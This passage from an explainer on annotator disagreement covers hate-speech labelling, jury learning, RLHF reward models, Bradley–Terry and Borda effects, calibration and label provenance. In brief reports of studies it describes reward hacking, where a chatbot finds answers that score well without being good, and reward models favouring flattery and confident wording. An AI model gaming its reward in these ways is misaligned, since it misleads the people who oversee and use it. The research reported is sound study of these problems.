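The researchers trained the same language model in three ways: on voted labels, on soft labels, and with a head for each of the 106 annotators who had judged at least 50 training posts. They measured accuracy against the voted labels of a test set of 1,892 posts, although the counts they give for the three categories add up to 1,924.

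| | Voted labels | Soft labels | Annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts voted "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Mean confidence on boundary errors | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

"Boundary" posts, on which annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive" and nobody chose "normal", made up 42.6% of the disputed test posts. Muhumuza and colleagues describe this as a concentration of disagreement, but an even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would already put about a third of two-way disputes there. Their significance test instead shows that posts voted "offensive" were disputed more often (68%) than those voted "hateful" (51%) or "normal" (36%). "Offensive" lies between the other two labels, so annotators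 who disagree with it can choose either a harsher or a milder one.

The study's best evidence on why annotators disagreed is the words they highlighted to justify their labels. For each pair of annotators, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. On boundary posts, this overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

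This suggests that annotators noticed the same things but had different thresholds for hatred. It is evidence against many of them having misread the post, but they could still have made other errors, such as highlighting the right slur and then misremembering how the instructions defined "hateful". If a post contains a single slur, almost everyone will highlight it, whether or not they consider the post hateful.

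### Averaging the heads combines them again

Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the probabilities from 106 heads to get one answer. They attribute this rule to Davani and colleagues, who actually took a majority vote of the heads' labels. Suppose seven heads give "hateful" a probability of 0.9 and three give it 0.1. The average is 0.66, so the model's answer is "hateful". The three low predictions only reduce its confidence, and the result is the same as if all ten heads had given 0.66.

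Averaging could therefore explain much of the fall in mean confidence on errors from 0.710 to 0.495. This fall is welcome, but it doesn't by itself show better calibration, because a model that was less confident about everything would also be less confident in its errors. The researchers acknowledge that averaging can obscure minority views. They suggest testing jury learning next, but HateXplain can't be used for this because it has no information about the annotators' backgrounds.

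The accuracy figures for disputed posts are also hard to interpret. If 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive, three random annotators will split two to one for "hateful" with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and two to one for "offensive" with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288. So when they disagree, "hateful" wins 0.432 / 0.720 = 60% of the time. Even a model that predicted public opinion exactly could match the voted label on only 60% of such disputed posts.

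The three models matched it on 59.5%, 60.5% and 55.3% of boundary posts. If the public typically splits 60 to 40 on these posts, the first two models have almost no room to improve, but if it splits 80 to 20, they could do much better. Three votes are too few to determine which split applies to any particular post.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training methods can't solve the problem and that it must be fixed earlier, during annotation. They propose replacing the distinction between "hateful" and "offensive" with a 1-to-5 scale of harm, and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts attack, with proper pay, content warnings and mental-health support. These may be good ideas, but the experiment mainly shows that soft labels and heads didn't help predict the winner of close three-person votes, which neither method is designed to do. The collapse to 24.5% on "offensive"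 posts is more worrying, though it may be partly because some heads were trained on as few as 50 posts.

A fairer test of annotator heads compares each head's predictions with its own annotator's labels. In the shared task on disagreement, Leonardelli and colleagues scored systems partly on the share of annotators whose labels the system predicted incorrectly. Suppose three people label a post "hateful", "hateful" and "offensive". A system that predicts "hateful" for all three has an error rate of one third and one that predicts every label correctly has an error rate of zero, whereas scoring against the majority label would count both as correct.

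### How much group membership explains

An average difference between two groups doesn't show what any one member thinks, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group information adds to a model that already has a separate head for each annotator. They used data from 5,002 annotators in the toxicity dataset behind jury learning, and added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. These layers didn't significantly improve the model, and assigning people to groups at random worked just as well.

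In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found that demographic details made almost no difference when a language model predicted the labels of annotators it had not seen before. They trained the model on five tasks, including politeness and offensiveness. For annotators it had already seen, adding age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but adding an arbitrary identification number for each person helped much more. The gains from demographics came mostly from people with a unique combination of characteristics, which the model could use to identify them.

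Other studies found demographic information more useful. One team in the shared task found nationality and ethnicity particularly helpful. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a model built around demographic groups that matched or beat jury learning, with the clearest gains on safety data where annotators often disagreed. How useful group information is probably depends on the task. Members of a group have more reason to differ from other annotators when judging a slur aimed at that group than when judging toxicity in general.

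Jury learning avoids the crudest form of the fallacy because it predicts individuals' labels and uses groups only to choose jurors. When its creators removed the annotators' identities and kept only their groups, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81. But if a juror must be "a woman", jury learning still chooses from the women who labelled the dataset, and they may not resemble the women on a particular website.

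Models also tend to be worst at predicting the labels of the people these methods are meant to include. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms, including a version of the annotator heads, on 46 English datasets. Predictions were less accurate for annotators who often disagreed with others. They were not significantly less accurate for annotators who had supplied fewer labels, which is surprising because Davani and colleagues had trouble with heads that saw few examples.

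Some frequent dissenters are careless, and no model could predict random clicking. But if the sincere ones are also hard to predict, the model may predict votes for them that are closer to the majority's view than their real votes, and a jury with seats reserved for them would represent them less well than it appears to. Gordon and colleagues recommend checking accuracy separately for each group, and it would be sensible to do the same for frequent dissenters.

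### Privacy and the choice of jurors

Annotator records detailed enough to fill a jury may also identify individuals. The 104 remaining annotators of the 350 DICES conversations are divided into two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, which makes 30 combinations. Each combination has between three and four people on average, but the 13 multiracial annotators average only about two per combination of gender and age. Anyone who knows that a colleague took part might be able to find that person's answers to questions about race and politics.

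Removing the demographic details and keeping anonymous ID numbers reduces this risk and, judging by the two Orlikowski studies, lowers accuracy only slightly. But without those details, a project can't reserve seats for a group. It can publish broader categories or restrict access to the full records, but it still has to decide how much detail it needs for its purpose.

Somebody also has to choose the jury. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that they raise the question of whose perspectives to preserve, and that they need richer data and more computing. Gordon and colleagues accept that a user could exclude a relevant group or pick racist jurors, and that a platform might blame the jury for decisions the platform is responsible for. They propose that organisations publish their juries' composition and let the people affected challenge it.

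Majority voting also uses a jury in effect, made up of whoever the project recruited. In the toxicity dataset, that implicit jury was 74% White, and nobody had to justify that makeup as a choice. Choosing the jury explicitly still leaves open who should be on it. A forum run by the community that uses the phrase as banter could reasonably give its members all twelve seats and leave the comment up, while a general news site might give them two seats and remove it, using the same predictions.

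## Preference comparisons and reward models

Annotators produce much of the data behind chatbots by reading a request and two possible replies, then choosing the better one. Ten annotators can split seven to three over the replies, just as they can over whether a comment is abusive. Here too, a project that keeps one value per item records only the majority's choice.

### From a choice to a score

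Chatbot developers use these choices in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual steps:

1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people.
2. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same request. In an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbots, someone asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, and the person preferred that answer.
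3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, with higher scores for the answers people prefer.
4. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. A penalty keeps it close to the model from the first step, because otherwise it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Comparisons are popular because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

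Both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. The formula is the logistic function again, applied to the gap between the scores, r_A − r_B. Solving for the gap gives ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer A. If 70% of people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If 60% do, it is about 0.41.

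The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 0.85 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 100.85 and 100, so a score shows only how an answer compares with others, not whether it is good.

### A gap of zero

Suppose a hundred people compare two replies that differ by one comma. They have no preference, so they pick at random and split about evenly. Another hundred people compare a blunt and a gentle review of someone's poem. Fifty strongly prefer the blunt one, and the other fifty strongly prefer the gentle one. The score gap is about zero in both cases, but a chatbot could give either reply without bothering anyone, while either review would annoy half its readers.

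Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, since only the first group would keep changing their answers. Annotators could also report ties or say how strongly they prefer an answer. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent the difference between the two cases, even if it learns from every vote.

Training on majority choices inflates reward gaps, just as it inflates a classifier's confidence. If 70% of people prefer the more detailed answer in a large set of similar comparisons, a reward model trained on every vote learns a gap of 0.85. With five-person panels, the majority prefers the more detailed answer 83.7% of the time, so a model trained on the majority choices learns a gap of 1.64, almost twice as large.

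### The Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a reward model learns when people's choices depend on "hidden context", which is information the model isn't given, such as who the annotator is, which criterion they had in mind, or what day it was. They prove that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it.

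Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three who rank A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the two who rank B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but B has the most points because all five people ranked it above C.

This happens because training adjusts the Bradley–Terry scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. If people compare each pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), and C wins 20%. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so B must end up with the highest score. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A.

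Removing C reverses the result, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed. With only two answers left, A has three points and B has two, and the fitted gap is 0.41 in A's favour.

Taking a majority vote on each pair first can also change the winner. Among the five people, A wins both of its pairwise votes, so it ranks first. If a large population were divided in the same proportions and a random panel voted on each pair, B would still win with panels of three, but A would win with panels of five.

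Borda counts also reward dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three supporters of A pretend to prefer C to B, the totals become six for A, five for C and four for B, so A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which some people have more at stake than others. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from wealthier families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. If one customer in five has a low income and gains 10 units of benefit from the information, while each of the others loses 1 unit by having to read it, including it gives an average benefit of 1.2 units, but 80% of the choices go against it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone, however many choices it has. They also warn that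 giving more weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences decide.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Many datasets contain only two answers per request, so there may be no C to remove. However, a reward model applies what it learns from one request to others, and A, B and C could be three styles of answer that appear throughout the data. Ranking by choices generally agrees with ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

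### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of scores, to show how its value varies with the hidden context. One version predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer:

P(A is preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, so it can represent an answer that half of people love and the other half hate.

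They tested both on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than from hidden context. With the version that used averages and standard deviations, the share was 89% for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone, and 53% for the mixture. The drop indicated that the mixed data combined conflicting standards, even though the reward model had no labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison.

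The researchers then tested the models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. The version with fixed scores ranked the harmful answer higher 32% of the time when it compared average scores, but only 13% of the time when it compared scores near the bottom of each answer's range. With both methods, it picked the more helpful answer to harmless requests 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement in safety therefore came from a cautious rule that marks down answers with widely varying scores. Learning the distributions made this rule possible but didn't help by itself.

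### Do models know what people dispute?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how often annotators disagree about chatbot answers. It uses the individual judgements behind two datasets that were previously available only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five each. The original HelpSteer2 release also left out the examples with the most disagreement.

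Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, even after researchers excluded cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disputes and often found more than one cause. The most common was a difference in length, which contributed to 38% of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two answers to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift had 356 and 53 words. Formatting and vague requests were also common causes. Errors in the answers, including factual mistakes, contributed to 14% of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

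The researchers then tested whether reward models could identify the disputed comparisons, treating a small score gap as a sign of dispute. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority choices scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on every vote was no better, with scores of 0.44 and 0.49. It did shrink the gaps where annotators agreed. On those comparisons in MultiPref, the average predicted share for the winning answer fell from 79% to 67%. But the disputed comparisons did not have smaller gaps than the rest.

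Models that predicted a range of scores did somewhat better. A version that also learned from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred an answer scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and picked the preferred answer about as accurately as the ordinary models. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.65. Siththaranjan and colleagues' training method scored 0.55 and 0.57, but picked the preferred answer much less accurately. These figures are well below 1, but they show that a reward model can learn something about which answers divide people if its design allows it.

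Language models used as judges in place of people have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that one common judging set-up declared a winner in 74% of the MultiPref comparisons on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it declared a winner slightly less often when annotators disagreed (57%) than when they agreed (65%).

### Why choices can't measure the spread

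If a reward model learns a standard deviation for each answer from people's choices alone, the size of that standard deviation means nothing by itself. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Suppose answer A has an average score of 1, answer B has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The formula predicts that 76% of people prefer A. If we multiply all four numbers by ten, the prediction is still 76%, so no number of choices can show which set of numbers is right.

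Their solution is to judge some answers individually against two fixed standards, or anchors, which might be "acceptable" and "good". Suppose we give the lower standard a score of 0 and the higher one a score of 1, and two answers get these results:

| | Judged at least acceptable | Judged good | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 84% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Second answer | 69% | 50% | 1 | 2 |

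Half of the judgements put each answer above the higher standard, so both averages are 1. On a bell curve, 84% of values lie above the point one standard deviation below the average, and 69% lie above the point half a standard deviation below it. The distance from 0 to 1 is therefore one standard deviation for the first answer and half a standard deviation for the second, so their standard deviations are 1 and 2. Two standards are enough because each answer has two unknowns, its average and its standard deviation.

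The researchers used scores from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, rather than asking people for the anchor judgements. They set the standards at chosen points in the range of those scores. The proof assumes that the anchor judgements vary in the same way as people's opinions, but a single score from a machine doesn't show how much people disagree. The learned standard deviations may partly reflect how well the new reward model can predict the machine's scores.

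After training on MultiPref, reward models with anchors picked the better answer 78% to 82% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 72% to 76% for models without anchors. But the anchored models had extra information from a strong model, so some of the gain may have come from copying that model's judgement.

Fang and colleagues also compared ordinary Bradley–Terry models trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority choices. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. With the HelpSteer3 dataset, training on vote shares gave a better score on RewardBench (0.169 against 0.178). With MultiPref, training on majority choices gave a better score on RewardBench (0.194 against 0.209) but a much worse one on a second test (0.295 against 0.236).

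The researchers then used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small chatbot, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The answers soon got worse when the reward model used for training had learned from majority choices. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, where the chatbot finds answers that score well without being good. The same thing happened with a reward model that learned standard deviations from vote shares but had no anchors, so keeping the votes was not enough to prevent the decline.

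### What a choice leaves out

An annotator who chooses one of two answers may consider both fine, but the choice doesn't record that. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation by asking 20 Malaysians to judge answers individually as acceptable or not. They used 107 prompts with three answers each, and three people judged each answer. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

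For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of the three judges. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable answers. Chua and colleagues argue that this hides legitimate cultural and historical points of view.

However, participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would be expected to have two or more majority-approved answers, which is almost exactly what the study found. This result shows that people often accept several answers, but it isn't evidence that different points of view explain why. The written reasons participants gave are better evidence for that. The study also didn't train a reward model. A Bradley–Terry model gives less popular answers lower scores rather than deleting them, and they become rare only if later training strongly favours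 the highest score.

Some choices may not express any preference, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

PRISM identified 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had scored both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these pairs. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

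Removing the least consistent annotators from the PluriHarms data reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half had given harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases results towards leniency. But someone who rates every alarming request at 100 will automatically look consistent, which could produce the same pattern. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes. The researchers say it's unknown whether filtering people this way would improve a reward model.

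Both datasets use ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than rating, especially when one is clearly better. As an inexpensive check, they suggest that projects repeat a small share of their comparisons, sometimes with different wording, to see whether people give the same answer.

### One reward model or many

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot trained on the combined choices of annotators, 60% of whom prefer direct answers and 40% answers with caveats. The chatbot will tend to be direct with everyone. Gârbacea argues that someone in the minority on length, formality and level of detail gets a chatbot that suits them on none of these, and that adapting to individuals could help such people without making the chatbot worse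 for others. She cites improvements of 15% to 30% from personalisation on a benchmark designed to test it.

One argument for a shared reward model is that a chatbot's answers can affect people other than its user. Someone who asks for help harassing a neighbour may sincerely prefer a helpful answer, but the neighbour has a stake too. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes many choices in AI development, including labels and training goals, as collective decisions in which everyone affected has a stake. It proposes comparing the rules for making those decisions using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. A shared standard is also easier for outsiders to inspect, and it can draw on everyone's votes, whereas a personal reward model may have only a few choices to learn from. If those choices are as unstable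 as some of the ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found, the personal model will partly learn the person's guesses.

Gârbacea acknowledges that personalised chatbots could trap people in filter bubbles, fix their current values or manipulate them. She proposes keeping the same safety rules for everyone and personalising within those limits. The disputes that Zhang and colleagues analysed suggest how to divide many choices between individual users and shared rules. Length and formatting were among the most common causes, and each user could choose them without affecting anyone else. Deciding whether to refuse a dangerous request needs a shared rule. Reserving seats for particular groups, as in jury learning, is one way to decide whose views shape that rule.

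### Does preference training cause overconfidence?

Language models usually become less well calibrated on factual questions after the further training that turns them into chatbots. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after that training, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 72%, but average calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised it to 0.22.

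Part of the problem is that chatbots are more confident in answers presented as their own. Their confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average than when the same answers were presented as the user's, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Presenting the chatbot's answer as the user's therefore improves calibration without retraining. The before-and-after comparison covers everything developers did to these models, including training on example answers, so it can't show how much of the worsening in calibration came from human preferences.

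Combining votes could contribute by widening the gaps between scores, but the last step of RLHF can sharpen a model's preferences even if it has learned from every vote. Developers maximise the average score minus τ times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The best solution multiplies the starting odds of giving answer A rather than B by e^(gap/τ). Suppose the starting model gives either answer equally often, and 70% of people prefer A:

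| Strength of the penalty, τ | Chance of A after training on every vote | Chance of A after training on majorities of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Majority voting clearly changes the chatbot's answers when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, the chatbot almost always gives answer A, regardless of its training data.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this sharpening "preference collapse". It doesn't necessarily mean overconfidence about facts, since a chatbot that always writes the more popular of two poems isn't making a factual error. But they argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not it is correct. The preference-trained models they tested had calibration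 errors of 14% to 20%. Further training on questions with known answers reduced these to between 2% and 7%.

Another possible cause is that annotators like confident wording. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over an accurate one that expresses doubt, and that reward models learn this preference. This is plausible, but the essay includes no measurements of it.

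The most direct evidence concerns reward models rather than annotators. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the answer. Chatbots also stated higher confidence after being trained on preferences than before. But the data used to train reward models rarely include stated confidence scores, so the preference for high scores can't have come directly from annotators. The reward models may have extended a preference for confident wording to numbers, or they may have treated a confidence of 9 out of 10 as a high mark for the answer.

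Reward models can also exaggerate people's tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested them on pairs of answers made to differ in features such as flattery and padding. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The study traces these biases to patterns in the training data, which suggests that a mild preference among annotators can become a strong one in the model.

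Overconfidence also appears when training involves no human preferences. Developers often train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reward only correct solutions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports severe overconfidence after this kind of training and argues that it follows from the method itself. Rewarding only correct answers does not encourage a model to express doubt. Suppose instead that a model that is right 70% of the time must state its confidence, and loses points equal to the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It loses 0.30 points on average if it always claims 100%, but 0.21 if it claims 70%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared reward functions on small language models. Models rewarded only for correctness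 were generally the most overconfident, and overconfidence decreased as the reward penalised it more.

Many tests of language models similarly encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model tuned to do well on them should always guess.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, show that the training objective can make a large difference to calibration even when the questions stay the same. They trained one model in several ways. Training it to reproduce correct answers cut its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO only reduced the error to 0.117 and reinforcement learning to 0.135. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm that first round did.

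None of these studies isolates the effect of combining votes on a finished chatbot's confidence. Researchers could do so by training four otherwise identical chatbots, two on every individual vote and two on majority choices. Within each pair, one would learn from ordinary answers and the other from answers edited to sound equally confident. If combining votes contributes to overconfidence, the chatbots trained on majority choices should be more overconfident with either kind of answer. If annotators' preference for confident wording contributes, editing the answers should reduce overconfidence in both pairs.

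## Recording where labels came from

The experiment with four chatbots would need a preference dataset that still includes the individual votes, and many projects don't keep them. The creators of the ImageNet photo collection no longer have the individual votes, so Cheng, Asi and Duchi had to simulate annotators for their largest test. People can still train models on ImageNet's final labels, but they can't look up which photographs the annotators disagreed about. New annotators could judge the photographs again, but their votes wouldn't show how the original labels came about.

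A project that stores only the majority label can't recover the individual votes, though it could have computed the majority from them at any time. Cheng, Asi and Duchi therefore argue that benchmark datasets should generally include the noisy labels, which can be cleaned later. But the votes alone don't show who cast them or under what conditions.

### The comment and its label have separate histories

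Label provenance is the record of how a label came about. It is easy to confuse with the more familiar data provenance, which Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) define in *Tracing the Data Trail* as "a record that describes the origins and processing of data". Read broadly, this definition includes labels, but they note that in practice data provenance mainly concerns the original source of a piece of data.

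Suppose someone posted the abusive comment on a Wikipedia discussion page in 2014, and ten crowdworkers judged it in 2016. Its data provenance covers the page, the author, the date of posting and the licence that allows others to copy it. Its label provenance covers the ten workers and the question they answered. A project can document either history fully and have no record of the other. For example, a company can learn from the licence whether it may use the comment, but not whether one worker or all ten judged it abusive.

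Labels in the same column of a file can also have different histories. Cheng, Asi and Duchi mention a collection of skin images in which laboratory tests of tissue confirmed the malignant cases and doctors decided the others by consensus. A model that calls a "benign" image malignant contradicts an opinion and may be right, while one that calls a "malignant" image benign contradicts a laboratory result. An accuracy score counts both as the same kind of mistake.

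### A record for the seven-to-three comment

A useful record has three levels: each judgement, each item and the project as a whole. For each judgement, it needs a code for the annotator, the time, the tool, and whether a machine suggested an answer. Here is an invented example for the comment that split annotators seven to three:

| Annotator | Started | Seconds spent | Tool | Machine's suggestion | Answer |
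|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A01 | 3 March, 09:12 | 14 | form 1 | none | abusive |
| A02 | 3 March, 09:40 | 11 | form 1 | none | abusive |
| A03 | 3 March, 10:05 | 19 | form 1 | none | abusive |
| A04 | 3 March, 10:31 | 9 | form 1 | none | abusive |
| A05 | 3 March, 11:02 | 16 | form 1 | none | abusive |
| A06 | 3 March, 11:20 | 12 | form 1 | none | abusive |
| A07 | 5 March, 14:03 | 6 | form 2 | not abusive | not abusive |
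| A08 | 5 March, 14:10 | 13 | form 2 | not abusive | abusive |
| A09 | 5 March, 14:26 | 5 | form 2 | not abusive | not abusive |
| A10 | 5 March, 14:41 | 7 | form 2 | not abusive | not abusive |

The six people who worked without suggestions all chose "abusive". Three of the four who saw the suggestion "not abusive" agreed with it, and they spent less time on the comment than anyone else. If the suggestions had made no difference, all three "not abusive" labels would have come from those four people in only 4 of 120 equally likely cases, or about 3%. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single comment and the four also worked on a different day, but the project can now make the same comparison across all its comments. If it had kept only the label distribution, a model would have learned the 70% to 30% split as though it reflected people's own opinions.

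The other two levels might look like this:

| Level | Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Votes | 7 abusive, 3 not abusive (the ten rows above) | How far did people disagree? |
| Item | Rule applied | Majority of ten, with an expert to break ties | How did ten answers become one? |
| Item | Adjudication | None | Did anyone overrule the vote? |
| Item | Recorded label | "Abusive", set on 6 March and not changed since | Which label did a model trained in April learn from? |
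| Project | Instructions | Version 2, with the full text and the date it replaced version 1 | What were annotators asked to decide? |
| Project | Recruitment | Crowdworkers in the United States who passed a ten-question test | Whose opinions could the votes include? |
| Project | Pay | 10 cents per comment, and nothing for rejected work | Did annotators have a reason to hurry or conform? |
| Project | Quality control | One hidden test question in every ten; votes of excluded workers kept in a separate file | Whose answers are missing, and why? |
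| Project | Machine suggestions | Switched on on 4 March; name and version of the model, with its prompt | Where did the suggested answers come from? |

The dates let readers connect entries at different levels of the record. If the project had also rewritten its instructions on 4 March, the new wording would be a second possible explanation for the three dissenting votes. The record should include pay and quality control because Miceli and Posada found that they can give annotators a reason to hide what they think. Even this record doesn't show why A08 rejected the suggestion. To find out, the project would have to ask for reasons, as VariErr did.

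### What researchers report

The largest survey of current practice covers research on language technology. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched for 34 terms, such as "annotator" and "human evaluation", in the titles and abstracts of papers published from 2018 to 2025 at major conferences and in a leading journal. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, to read the 1,995 matching papers and fill in a 26-category form for each annotation task. After they dropped papers with no usable annotation, 1,603 papers and 2,667 tasks remained.

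To test the method, at least two people filled in the same form for each of 41 other papers, then settled their differences by discussion or with a third reader. Two people working separately gave the same answer 79.2% of the time, and Gemini matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time.

| Detail reported | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 90% |
| Number of items | 86% |
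| Number of annotators per item | 65% |
| Instructions, in a form that others could reuse | 34% |
| A specific amount of pay | 28% |
| Annotators' command of the language | 24% |
| Training | 19% |
| Annotators' gender | 6% |
| Disagreement kept as a label distribution | 0.5% |

The last row covers 14 tasks. Papers reported a majority vote for another 336. For about three quarters of tasks, they described no method of resolving disagreement, though this group includes tasks with a single annotator and tasks where researchers averaged scores. The form allowed only one method per task, so the count of 14 may leave out projects that chose a label by vote but also released the votes.

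Kunilovskaya and colleagues count expertise as reported for 86.5% of tasks, but this includes the about 40% of tasks that Gemini judged to need no special knowledge. Papers described the annotators' expertise for only about 47% of tasks. The figure for instructions is uncertain because two people who read the same paper agreed only 66% of the time on whether it provided instructions that others could reuse.

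Reporting has improved overall. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks with reusable instructions rose from 20% to 40%, and the share that stated a specific amount of pay rose from 18% to 32%, but the share that gave the number of annotators per item fell from 69% to 63%. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotators. Overall reporting was already rising before then and rose more slowly afterwards, so the study found no evidence that the checklist brought a large immediate improvement. Papers that used annotators to evaluate a model's output reported less than papers that used them to build a dataset, even though such evaluations often support a paper's main claim.

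The audit measures only what papers disclose, and a laboratory may hold records that it never mentioned. The keyword search also favoured papers that emphasise their annotation, so the true reporting rates may be lower than the audit found.

### Describing a project or keeping its judgements

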